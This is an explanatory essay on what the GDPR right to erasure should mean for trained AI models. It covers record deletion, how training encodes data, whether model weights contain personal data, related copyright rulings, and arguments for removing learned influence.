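# What erasure should mean for AI models: from deleting records to removing learned influence

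## How records are erased and how a model learns from them

The right to erasure, better known as the right to be forgotten, lets a person require an organisation to delete the data it holds about them. In the European Union, this right is set out in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data protection law in application since May 2018. The article applies most easily to records such as customer files, patient notes and forum posts. Training an AI model turns examples into a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the model's output. An organisation can delete every example and still have the parameters, which retain the examples' effect on the model, known as their learned influence. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what erasure should mean in that situation. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what the law requires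 for ordinary records and what training does with data.

### What Article 17 asks for

The GDPR calls the person whom the data concern the data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data the controller. Any data subject may ask for erasure, normally free of charge. The controller has to comply only if one of six grounds applies, which the regulation's third chapter, *Rights of the data subject*, sets out:

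- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
- the person withdraws their consent, and the controller has no other legal ground for using the data;
- the person objects to the use, and the controller has no overriding legitimate reason to go on (an objection to direct marketing always succeeds);
- the controller used the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase them;
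- an online service collected the data from a child on the strength of consent.

Unlawful use is the ground for erasure that applies most directly to AI. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* gives the example of a company that trains a model without a proper legal basis.

The right to erasure has five exceptions. A controller may keep data it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics, or for legal claims. The research exception applies only where erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it. The *Datenschutzbericht 2018*, the annual report of Austria's data protection authority (the Datenschutzbehörde), describes a typical case about legal claims. A job applicant wanted a company to delete the application, but the authority let the company keep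 it for seven months. The applicant had six months to sue for discrimination, and the authority allowed one more for the claim to arrive.

Article 12(3) gives the controller one month to tell the person what it has done about the request. The controller may take two further months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it explains the delay within the first month. A controller that refuses must also give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain to an authority or go to court. The one-month deadline applies only to the answer, while Article 17 requires the erasure itself "without undue delay" and sets no fixed number of days.

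The GDPR does not define erasure. An older German statute described it more specifically, according to the Leiden Law Blog. Under the GDPR, authorities and courts have had to decide case by case what counts, and they have accepted several forms, including purging, anonymisation and the removal of links from search results.

### Erasing ordinary records

Even a simple customer record usually exists in more than one copy. Most organisations back up their systems at intervals so that they can restore everything after a failure or a ransomware attack. A backup is useful because it is complete, and removing one person's data from it may be difficult and may damage the backup.

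Regulators differ on whether data must be erased from backups. In Britain, which kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, *Right to erasure*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), allows data to stay in a backup until the next scheduled overwriting, provided the controller puts it "beyond use" and does not use it for any other purpose. The Polish authority is stricter. ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups* reports that the authority's November 2025 bulletin requires deletion from backups too, and expects controllers to choose backup systems that allow it. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, takes a position between the two. It accepts that altering a backup is not always wise, and in that case asks controllers to keep a list of erasure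 requests and carry them out again on any system they restore.

The British position is the interesting one for AI because the GDPR already has a separate name, restriction of processing, for data that a controller stores but does not otherwise use. People can request it under Article 18 if, for instance, they would rather have unlawfully used data frozen than erased. The ICO in effect tolerates something close to restriction as a stage on the way to erasure. It can do so because a new backup eventually overwrites the old one.

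Copies held by others are even harder to erase. Under Article 19, a controller must tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the controller made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. Notifying others does not itself delete their copies, and the original publisher may not know about a company that collected the page from the open web for a training set.

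A controller may be able to anonymise data instead of deleting it, since the GDPR does not apply to information that no longer relates to an identifiable person. In the case that the Austrian authority decided on 5 December 2018, a man asked his former insurer to erase everything about him. According to LHR's *GDPR*, a German law firm's account of the case, the insurer deleted his contact details and the offers it had prepared for him, and stopped all advertising. It kept the information on his past contracts, but replaced his name and address with those of "Max Mustermann", the German equivalent of John Doe, who was given the same gender and date of birth. The man complained, arguing that anonymised data can sometimes be traced back to a person and that real deletion should take priority.

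The complainant lost, and the decision is final. Because the regulation's definition of processing lists "erasure or destruction" as alternatives, the Datenschutzbehörde concluded that erasure need not mean destruction and that the controller may choose its method. It set what it calls a strict standard, under which neither the controller nor anyone else may be able to restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. The insurer satisfied the authority with screenshots and a step-by-step description of its process. Yet according to another law firm, Wolf Theiss, in its *Austrian GDPR-tracker*, the authority also held that complete irreversibility is unnecessary. Whether data meet the standard therefore depends on how much effort it would take to restore the link, which changes with technology. A date of birth, a gender and a contract history considerably reduce the number of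 people the data could describe, and a different authority might have found the person too easy to identify. Both firms also report that merely blocking access to data that are still there does not count as erasing them.

The EDPB found that controllers commonly anonymise records instead of deleting them, but that some only mask part of a record or replace the name with a code. The person remains identifiable, so this does not meet the erasure request. The EDPB also cites *Nowak*, a 2017 judgment on examination scripts in which the EU's Court of Justice described erasure as meaning that the scripts are "destroyed". That wording fits poorly with the Austrian reading, although the court was not deciding whether anonymisation would be enough.

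The EDPB's report on a coordinated enforcement action is the broadest evidence available on how organisations handle erasure day to day. During 2025, 32 authorities questioned controllers about their practice, nine through formal investigations and 23 through initial fact-finding. Of the 764 controllers that answered, more than half were public bodies, and most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The report lists seven recurring problems: missing procedures, poor staff training, too little information for the public, misuse of the exceptions, unclear retention periods, backups, and weak anonymisation.

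Some of the problems are basic. Seventeen authorities found controllers whose procedure for erasure requests was missing, incomplete or seldom reviewed. Some controllers thought that letting customers close their accounts erased their data, though the data stayed in internal systems. One thought emails fell outside the right by default. Half of the authorities had concerns about backups, which many controllers left out without giving a reason. The true picture may well be worse, because most of the 7,943 controllers the authorities approached did not reply, and the EDPB names fear of an investigation as one possible reason. All seven problems concern ordinary records, so controllers had trouble with erasure even before it was applied to models.

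### What training does with a record

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. A very small one might predict a child's height in centimetres from the child's age in years:

height = *a* + *b* × age

Here *a* and *b* are the parameters. Suppose a developer starts with rough values, *a* = 80 and *b* = 5, and trains the model on a file of children's ages and heights. The first child is six years old and 118 cm tall. The formula gives 80 + 5 × 6 = 110, which is 8 cm too short. The training program measures this error with a single number called the loss, commonly the square of the gap, which here is 64. Calculus then gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, −16 for *a* and −96 for *b*. These two rates together are the gradient. The program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.001, *a* becomes 80.016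 and *b* becomes 5.096, and the prediction for this child rises to about 110.6 cm, slightly closer to the true height.

The program then takes the next child and does the same again, usually going through the whole file many times. In symbols, with θ for all the parameters, *x* for the example, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for its gradient and η for the step size, each step is

new θ = θ − η ∇*L*(θ; *x*)

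Suppose the second child is ten years old and 136 cm tall. The formula now predicts 131.0 cm, and the correction changes *b* to 5.196 and *a* to 80.026. The six-year-old's record has no separate place in these two numbers, because both children's records changed both of them.

The developer also cannot remove the first child's influence by subtracting what that record added to *b*. The record added 0.096, and subtracting it leaves 5.100. But if the program had trained on the ten-year-old's record alone, starting from *b* = 5, it would have reached 5.120. The results differ because the first correction raised the formula's predictions, which left a smaller error for the second child's record to correct. In a run over millions of examples, every correction depends in this way on all the earlier ones.

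Large language models learn by the same loop. The example is a stretch of text, and the model's output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so it is about 3.9 if that probability was 2% and about 0.5 if it was 60%. Developers usually average the loss over a batch of many texts before each step, which mixes the contributions further, and a step can shift billions of parameters by tiny amounts. Afterwards, people can seldom tell what a given parameter represents. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find an entry and delete it, whereas a training example has no such place in a model.

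Parts of an individual record can still survive in the model. Developers train models to generalise, which means to give good outputs for inputs that were not in the training data. After enough training, the height formula gives a sensible figure for a nine-year-old whom nobody measured. A model can also memorise a piece of training data, which means that its parameters encode the piece in a way that lets the model reproduce it closely. If a dentist's private telephone number appears on a web page, and a language model's training data contains many copies of that page, the model may complete the words before the number with the right digits. No pattern in other people's telephone numbers would produce those digits, so the model must have got them from that page or its copies.

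A model with two parameters is too small to store the heights of a thousand children, but one with billions of parameters can store many telephone numbers. Most learning in useful models is generalisation, according to Bogen and colleagues. These models also memorise some of their training data exactly or almost exactly, and researchers are still studying how generalisation and memorisation are related.

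Suppose the dentist asks for erasure, and the developer deletes the page and every copy of it from the training files, including backups. The parameters do not change, because they have already been calculated, just as *b* stays at 5.196 after someone shreds the list of children. The model will still complete the sentence with the same digits. Whether Article 17 applies to the parameters is in dispute, and depends partly on whether they count as personal data. If it does apply, the developer could delete the whole model, which Bogen and colleagues regard as an extreme reading of the law, since the model also learned from the data of thousands of other people or more. The developer could instead train a new model from the start without the page. That works for the dentist's record, but it is often too expensive for today's largest models, and the developer may have to do it again for another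 request the following week.

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data, known as the forget set, from a trained model while preserving the rest of what the model learned. It is meant to take less computation than retraining the model from scratch. Since around 2016, technical experts and policymakers have proposed it as a way to honour erasure requests.

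## Whether a trained model contains personal data

Article 17 entitles people to the erasure of personal data and of nothing else. A developer who receives a request can therefore try to argue that it does not reach the model. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The right to erasure covers only personal data.
2. Information is personal data only if it relates to a person whom someone has identified or could identify.
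3. The parameters of a trained model hold no information that relates to a person, or, if they do, nobody could realistically use it to identify that person.
4. A trained model therefore contains no personal data, and the right to erasure requires no change to it.

The first two steps come straight from the regulation, and hardly anyone disputes them. The dispute is over the third step, which gives two separate reasons, either of which would be enough to support the conclusion. That conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because a request would still apply to the training files and to whatever a chatbot writes about the person.

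### Whether parameters relate to anyone

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) is the fullest official defence of the view that a model's parameters do not relate to any person. It starts from the fact that language models work with tokens, each represented by a number. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model does not contain the name itself. Training only adjusts how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in a given context, compared with, say, "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort.

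The commissioner then compares these fragments with what the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The fragment "ller" points to nobody, and a number linking it to "Mü" reflects a pattern of the German language. On this view, the information does not relate to a person, so it does not matter who could identify whom. The commissioner also rejects the comparison with an encrypted file, because the right key restores such a file completely, whereas no key restores a model's training data.

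On this view, data protection law does not apply to storing a language model on a server, and a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, because only the developer is responsible for the violation. If a chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can demand access, correction or erasure for the system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in 2023. Francis, Do and Gray report in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the Danish authority would treat a successful attack on a model as a data breach, but would still not regard the model as personal data.

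If a model contained no personal data because its fragments relate to nobody, neither would an ordinary letter stored on a computer. The computer stores the letter as codes for single characters, and the code for "M" relates to nobody. The letter is about Mia Müller because of how the characters are arranged. The question for a model is whether the parameters together fix such an arrangement, so that the model produces a sentence about her because it was in the training data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) takes this view, saying that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the link, and that training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Nobody can restore the whole training set, but this matters little to the dentist who wants a private telephone number erased, since the request concerns only that number.

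Some models even contain copies of training records. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, give the example of support vector machines, which store selected training examples and classify new cases by comparing them with those examples. Language models are not built like that, but Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), states that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. In a more defensible version of the Hamburg view, set out in the law firm VISCHER's blog post *Language models with and without personal data*, a language model contains only the few pieces of personal data that it memorised because they appeared often in training.

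### Whether anyone could identify the person

If parameters can hold information about a person, the argument that a model contains no personal data depends on nobody being realistically able to extract it. Veale and colleagues examined this in 2018, before large language models became the main concern. They describe a model inversion attack, in which an organisation has a model trained on one dataset and a second dataset about some of the same people, and uses the model and the second dataset to estimate what the first contained. Researchers had already recovered patients' genetic markers this way, using demographic details and a model for dosing a blood-thinning drug. In other work, researchers reconstructed faces from a face recognition system well enough for skilled crowdworkers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Membership inference reveals only whether a given person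 was in the training set, but for a hospital's model that may be sensitive enough.

Veale and colleagues based their legal argument on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. The GDPR still treats such data as personal because anyone with the key can link the code back to the person. They argued that an invertible model resembles the coded dataset, with the organisation's other data serving as the key. The Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that data can be personal even when someone else holds the key. However, Veale and colleagues knew of no inversion attacks outside research. They also found it arbitrary to make people's rights depend on a security flaw, since someone may well want to be removed from a model that nobody can invert.

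The Hamburg Commissioner replies that the court disregards means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and that extraction from a language model may be both. An attacker needs expertise, and needs the training data to tell a memorised sentence from an invented one. Even a match with that data might be a coincidence. Getting round a developer's safeguards could also break German criminal law. The commissioner mentions one study whose queries cost only 200 dollars, but objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' skill and time, and the nine terabytes of text they checked the results against.

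A model might produce a common sentence by coincidence, but it is unlikely to produce someone's telephone number that way, because a random guess at seven digits has a one in ten million chance of being right. The answer can sometimes be checked by dialing the number, without searching terabytes of text.

In its opinion of December 2024, the EDPB declined to give one answer for all models. Ireland's authority had asked whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered that it does not. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For the rest, authorities must look at two likelihoods:

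- that someone extracts personal data directly from the model;
- that someone obtains such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident.

Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may need to be more resistant to attack than a model that only a company's employees can access. Output filters can lower the second likelihood, but they don't protect against someone who has the model's parameters. If a model passes tests against known attacks, that is evidence only that it resists those attacks.

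The EDPB also places the burden of proof on the controller. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that a model is anonymous, it may find that the controller has breached its duty of accountability. National authorities still decide each case, but they must take utmost account of the opinion, which leaves little room for Hamburg's blanket answer. If the controller does prove anonymity, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, even if the training was unlawful. Anonymity is therefore also a candidate standard for adequate removal.

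### Applying the 2026 draft guidelines to a model

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* give authorities a more detailed way to assess whether a trained model contains personal data. The EDPB adopted them as a draft on 7 July 2026, and the public could comment until 30 October, according to the law firm Sidley's post *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*. The guidelines cover anonymised data generally and mention AI models only briefly, so applying them to a model takes some interpretation.

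Information relates to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. The dentist's number, for example, relates to the dentist by content. Figures that seem to describe only groups can also relate to individuals if some technique can extract information about individuals from them. Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. This doesn't always require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" is enough because only one person on the street fits.

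The draft then sets three criteria. Data that meet all of them count as anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis.

*No Record Isolation* requires that the data contain no unique combination of values relating to a single individual. The EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to one individual, however the data are arranged, so a file of parameters doesn't pass just because it has no rows. A memorised web page with the dentist's name, practice and number would fit that definition once someone had extracted it, so for a model this criterion also depends on extraction.

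*No Linkage* is about whether someone can link the data to other information about the same person. Suppose a model trained on medical case reports reproduces one about an unnamed woman of 41 with a rare tumour in a small town. A local newspaper story about her could supply her name. The EDPB expects data to meet this criterion if it exists nowhere else and does not correlate with similar information about the person. Text collected from the web will often fail that condition.

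*No Inference* suits models best, and the EDPB names them under it. Nobody should be able to draw an inference from the data that is both specific, meaning that it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful. A meaningful inference can affect the person's rights and interests, relies on the data under test, and could not have come from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. The draft includes a comparison that makes the last part precise. Let *D* be the original data, *D′* the same data without the records of one person, and *A* the process that turns original data into the data under test. For a model, *A* is training. The comparison is between

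*A*(*D*) and *A*(*D′*)

where *A*(*D′*) is a retrained model, one trained from the start without that person's records. If an inference about the person works equally well with both models, it comes from the population. If it works only with *A*(*D*), it comes from the person's own records.

Only the model trained on the dentist's page would complete the telephone number. Models trained with and without the page would both guess that the dentist has a degree in dentistry. That guess is about an identifiable person and probably true, but it is not evidence that the model contains the dentist's personal data. The EDPB gives a similar example of a bank whose past loans show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. Applying the pattern to a new customer produces personal data about that customer, but does not make the loan data personal. The EDPB prefers that a controller trace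 how an inference arises. If tracing is impossible, for instance because the processing is opaque, the controller can compare the results with and without the data in question. Tracing will often be impossible for a large language model, and the comparison would require a second training run. If neither method is available, the controller may show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population at large.

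Language models also make things up, and one of the EDPB's examples is relevant here. An entity infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right, but cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a violation. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot gives plausible telephone numbers for a thousand people and one is correct, this might not count as a violation when judged from the position of a user who cannot tell which one it is. But the user could easily check a number by calling it, and the developer could look it up in the training data. I expect controllers to rely heavily on this example if it stays in the final version.

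A technique counts even if it succeeds against only one individual. If a dataset mixes anonymous and personal data and its holder does not treat the two separately, the GDPR covers the whole dataset. There is no obvious way to separate the two within a model's parameters, so a single memorised record could bring the whole model under the regulation.

### Personal data for one holder, anonymous for another

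The draft guidelines follow *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The height formula from the previous section shows how. After the first correction, its parameters were *a* = 80.016 and *b* = 5.096. Someone with only these two numbers learns nothing about any particular child. The developer also knows that training started from 80 and 5 with a step size of 0.001. The change in *b* equals the change in *a* multiplied by the child's age, so the age is 0.096 ÷ 0.016 = 6. The change in *a* is twice the error multiplied by the step size, so the error was 0.016 ÷ 0.002 = 8 cm. The original formula predicts 110 cm at age 6, so the child's height was 110 + 8 = 118 cm. If the developer remembers whose record came first, the parameters are personal data for the developer.

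In practice, the difference is more likely to come from the other records each party holds. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient notes without names and licenses a copy to a software company. The model occasionally reproduces an unusual note, and only the hospital can match it to a patient's file. The patient could then ask the hospital to erase the data from its copy but would have no claim against the company, even though the two copies are identical.

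The EDPB limits this result. If the company runs the model on the hospital's behalf, data that are personal for the hospital are also personal for the company. If the company is reasonably likely to pass the model on to someone who may be able to identify patients, the data become personal for that transfer and, indirectly, for the company itself. A developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download would struggle to rule out such a recipient. A licence that forbids extraction does not count as a legal prohibition, and a legal prohibition counts only if it works in practice. The answer can also change with time, since the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification easier. These limits weaken Hamburg's argument that extraction doesn't matter because it is too laborious or illegal.

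The European Commission wants to write a stronger version of the relative approach into the GDPR. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. That would help the software company in the example, which under the EDPB's reading has to consider who might receive the model next. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the new definition. The European Parliament and the Council must both approve the change, and the EDPB's July draft still uses the existing definition.

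The proposal would also confirm that developers may rely on their legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, subject to a balancing test and an unconditional right to object. If sensitive data, such as data about health, ended up in a training set or a model despite precautions, the developer would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them from being used in outputs or disclosed. Requiring removal from a model makes sense only if a model can contain personal data, so the Commission evidently does not share Hamburg's view.

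### California's test of capability

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), which the governor signed in September 2024, amends the state's consumer privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Staff at the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2024), said the list of formats underscores what the law already meant. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was dismayed by the Hamburg paper and found it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data.

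An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", but the enacted text refers instead to systems, which it does not define. As Francis and colleagues point out, a system may include the interface and other components around the model, and the legislature's own analysis suggested that a business might comply with a deletion request by filtering outputs. It is therefore uncertain whether Californian law treats the weights themselves as containing personal data.

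An industry coalition including the trade association CCIA (2024) called the wording "inaccurate and misleading" and asked for a veto. The objection had some merit, because a system can output information it does not contain. Read literally, the Californian test would cover a chatbot that can find the dentist's number by searching the web, even if its model was never trained on the page.

In another respect, the law covers much less than the GDPR, because it excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public. If the dentist put the number online, the model that memorised it may hold no personal information under Californian law. The earlier draft did not extend this exclusion to data gathered by automated mass extraction, but the legislature dropped that provision.

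### Whether weights hold a copy

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025, two of them gave answers a week apart that seem to conflict.

GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI argued, much as the Hamburg Commissioner had, that its models store no particular text and that their parameters only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The Regional Court rejected this on 11 November. It found that the lyrics are "reproducibly fixed in the models", in the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. The models had produced the lyrics without deceptive prompts. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the copyright exception for text and data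 mining covered preparing the training material but not memorisation in the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In July 2026, GEMA also won most of a case against the music generator Suno, but that judgment was not final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de.

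The London case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Getty argued that copying during training was enough to make it one, and did not claim that the weights stored its photographs. On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but that a model which has never stored or reproduced the works is not one. She accepted that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal.

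The Munich and London decisions conflict less than they appear to. In the Munich case the models returned the lyrics on request, while in London nobody claimed that the weights contained the pictures. Both decisions are compatible with the view that a model contains only the training data it has memorised. They cannot settle the data protection question, because copyright protects the form of a work, not the information in it. A chatbot that describes someone's illness in new words may disclose personal data without copying any text.

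### Containing a record and being influenced by it

Training on Getty's photographs changed the weights of the model in the London case, but in the judge's view the weights contained none of the photographs. Personal data can also influence a model without being contained in it. A record influences a model if training without it would have produced different parameters. The model contains information from the record only if someone can extract that information and could not have extracted it from a model trained without the record.

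Suppose the developer trains the height formula on a thousand children. Leaving out the six-year-old would change *a* and *b* slightly, so the record has influenced both. But someone with only the finished formula cannot work back to 118 cm, because that would now require the other 999 records and a full account of the training. The dentist's telephone number has influenced a language model and is also contained in it, since the right prompt makes the model output it. If the right to erasure covers only what a model contains, the dentist can invoke it but the child's parents cannot, even though their child's record changed the formula.

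## Reasons for and against extending erasure to learned influence

The dentist's telephone number stays in the language model after the developer deletes every copy of the web page, and the child's record still affects the height formula after someone shreds the file. In 2022 the legal scholar Tiffany Li named this lasting effect of deleted data the "algorithmic shadow". Wilf-Townsend (2025) uses the term in *The Deletion Remedy* to explain why deleting only the data can leave some of the harm in place.

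Whether developers should have to remove all of the data's learned influence depends on what erasure is for. It could serve to prevent disclosure, to restore control to someone who has withdrawn consent, to deny a developer the gain from data it should not have used, or to stop a person's past from defining them. Deleting an ordinary record often serves all of these purposes, but for a model, a measure that serves one may not serve the others.

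### Preventing disclosure

1. Some information about a person can harm them if others learn it.
2. Erasure exists to keep others from learning it.
3. A model can disclose such information after the developer has deleted the records.
4. Erasure should therefore cover whatever a model can still disclose.

Good evidence supports the third step. Wilf-Townsend cites work in which Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages of training data word for word from ChatGPT. Language models have also output people's names and addresses.

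The argument applies to the dentist's number but not to the child's height, which nobody can recover from the finished formula. It also does not depend on how the developer prevents the disclosure. A filter that never failed would protect the dentist as well as changing the parameters would, at least while the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

Inference is harder to deal with, because erasing one person's influence protects that person only from disclosures that depend on their own data. Models can estimate someone's health, sexual orientation or political beliefs from seemingly innocent data, and Wilf-Townsend points out that this can harm people whose data were never in the training set. If a retailer's model has learned from a million customers which purchases tend to precede a birth, it can guess from a new customer's purchases that she is pregnant. Removing her own record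 would not help, because the model learned the pattern from other customers' records.

### Restoring control

1. People are entitled to decide whether an organisation uses their data.
2. A person who withdraws consent ends the organisation's permission to use them.
3. Running a model is a use of the data that helped to set its parameters.
4. The organisation must therefore remove the data's influence or stop running the model.

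This argument has the widest scope of the four because it applies even if the influence is harmless and undetectable. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) defend a similar argument. They base the right to erasure on autonomy, dignity and control, and hold that people lose meaningful control when their data continue to shape a model's output, even indirectly.

*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) argues by analogy that if a state collected detailed information about its citizens' whereabouts, even a fully credible promise never to use or share it would not satisfy them, because the state should not have the information at all. This is a good reason to think the dentist can object to a model that contains the number, even behind a perfect filter. It is a weaker reason to remove influence when the model does not contain the data itself.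 The child's record is closer to the case of a state that used location data to plan a bus route and then destroyed the data. Citizens might still resent the collection, but few would insist that the state change the route.

The third step of the argument is the most open to dispute. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a developer can say that it finished using the data when it finished training. The person who withdrew consent can answer that the developer runs the model every day and that the data are part of the reason it works. Both descriptions are accurate, and the regulation's text does not specify whether using something made from data counts as using the data.

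Extending erasure to learned influence might also benefit few people, because most don't know which models have learned from their data. Waldman (2022), in *Privacy's Rights Trap*, argues that individual rights of control put the burden of regulation on individuals and do not address the social harms of the data economy. Aslam and colleagues make a similar complaint about Stability AI, which let artists opt out of the training data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 3 but left them to find and tag their own pictures.

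### Denying the developer its gain

1. Nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.
2. A developer that trains a model on data it had no right to use does wrong.
3. The developer profits from this to the extent that the data made the model more valuable.
4. The developer should therefore lose that part of the model's value.

This argument applies even if a model never reveals anything, because the model can still earn money, and companies usually want data to build something with. Keeping the model may also help the company train the next one. But the argument covers only unlawful use, so it does not support erasure for someone who gave valid consent and later changed their mind.

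It also limits how much the developer should lose. Lawyers call the remedy disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up the profit attributable to the wrong. Wilf-Townsend illustrates the limit with Shakespeare, whose complete works come to 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare's share would be

1,180,000 ÷ 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000009%

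If training GPT-4 on Shakespeare had been unlawful, deleting the whole model would be out of proportion to the gain. The plays may help it discuss *Hamlet*, but they contribute little to its ability to write software or translate a contract.

Instead of requiring removal, regulators could leave the model unchanged and fine the company enough to take away its profit. Wilf-Townsend argues that regulators struggle to set the right amount, and that a company that has paid for past conduct will keep using the model if further use costs it nothing. Removing the influence takes away the benefit itself, so no one has to calculate what it is worth.

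### Letting go of the past

Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, argues that people can have a moral duty to forget. Basu, a philosopher, writes about human memory and internet search, but the argument extends to models with one more premise, the fourth below:

1. Everyone has a fundamental interest in shaping their own identity and how they present themselves to others.
2. Other people damage that interest when they hold on to a story about someone that no longer fits.
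3. Other people therefore have a duty to let such stories go, unless weightier considerations count against it.
4. A model that keeps connecting a person with an old story has the same effect on that interest.
5. Whoever runs the model should therefore put an end to the connection.

Aslam and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with an invented case. Anonymous posts falsely accuse a man called Dorian of fraud. The forums delete the posts, but a language model has already learned from them. His name is unusual, so the model repeats the accusation even when users ask about something else.

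Basu describes three forms of forgetting. No-trace forgetting destroys information completely, as American juvenile courts once aimed to do with the records of young offenders. Archival forgetting lets information fade into the background, like an email on the 137th page of an inbox. Siloing keeps information out of contexts where it does not belong. For example, a doctor who meets a patient in a shop should not bring up the patient's rash.

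The last two forms are often enough. In *Google Spain*, the 2014 judgment that made the right to be forgotten famous, Mario Costeja González objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his home over debts he had long since settled. The EU's Court of Justice left the notices online but made Google remove the links. Basu adds that if the notices had existed only in print, in a library, they would have been practically forgotten after a while. By the same reasoning, a chatbot does enough for this purpose if it no longer mentions the sale when users ask about him.

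Models that make decisions are an exception. If a model that ranks job applicants gives Costeja González a lower score because of his old debts, his past still defines him, even though the model discloses nothing. Basu comments that people who keep a memory from affecting them in effect treat it as forgotten. A developer could meet that standard by ensuring that the debts no longer affect his score, without having to undo whatever his record taught the model about debtors in general.

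Basu also argues that people who learn something by violating another person's privacy normally have a duty to forget it, much as American courts exclude evidence that the police gathered unlawfully. This version of the duty is closer to the argument about gain because it depends on how people obtained the information, not on whether it is outdated.

Preventing disclosure and letting go of the past thus require a developer to address influence that leads a model to reveal information about a person or disadvantage them because of their past. Only the arguments from control and gain support removing influence that has neither effect, and most objections to extending erasure are to removing that kind of influence.

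### Objections and replies

**One record hardly matters.** If Shakespeare's works make up 0.000009% of a training set, a 500-token web page makes up about 0.000000004%, so removing it seems to benefit no one.

A record's share of the data is a poor guide to its effect. A model can memorise a telephone number from a few pages. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (Pawelczyk, Leemann, Biega and colleagues, 2022) shows that deleting a few records can also have a large effect on recourse, which is advice to people whom a model has turned down about what they could change to get a better decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that an income of €40,000 would be enough. If the bank then deletes two other customers' records and updates its model, the threshold might rise to €40,200, and the applicant who has worked up to €40,000 would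 be refused again. In the paper's experiments, removing as few as two records invalidated up to 95% of such advice. This worst case is so severe partly because recourse tends to recommend the smallest change that would work, which leaves people just past the threshold. Most pairs of records in most models will matter far less.

Small contributions also add up. A company that took photographs from a million people could truthfully tell each person that their photographs made no noticeable difference, and on that basis keep a model it could not have built without them. This is a good argument for removing the million contributions together, but it does not show that removing any single one would achieve much.

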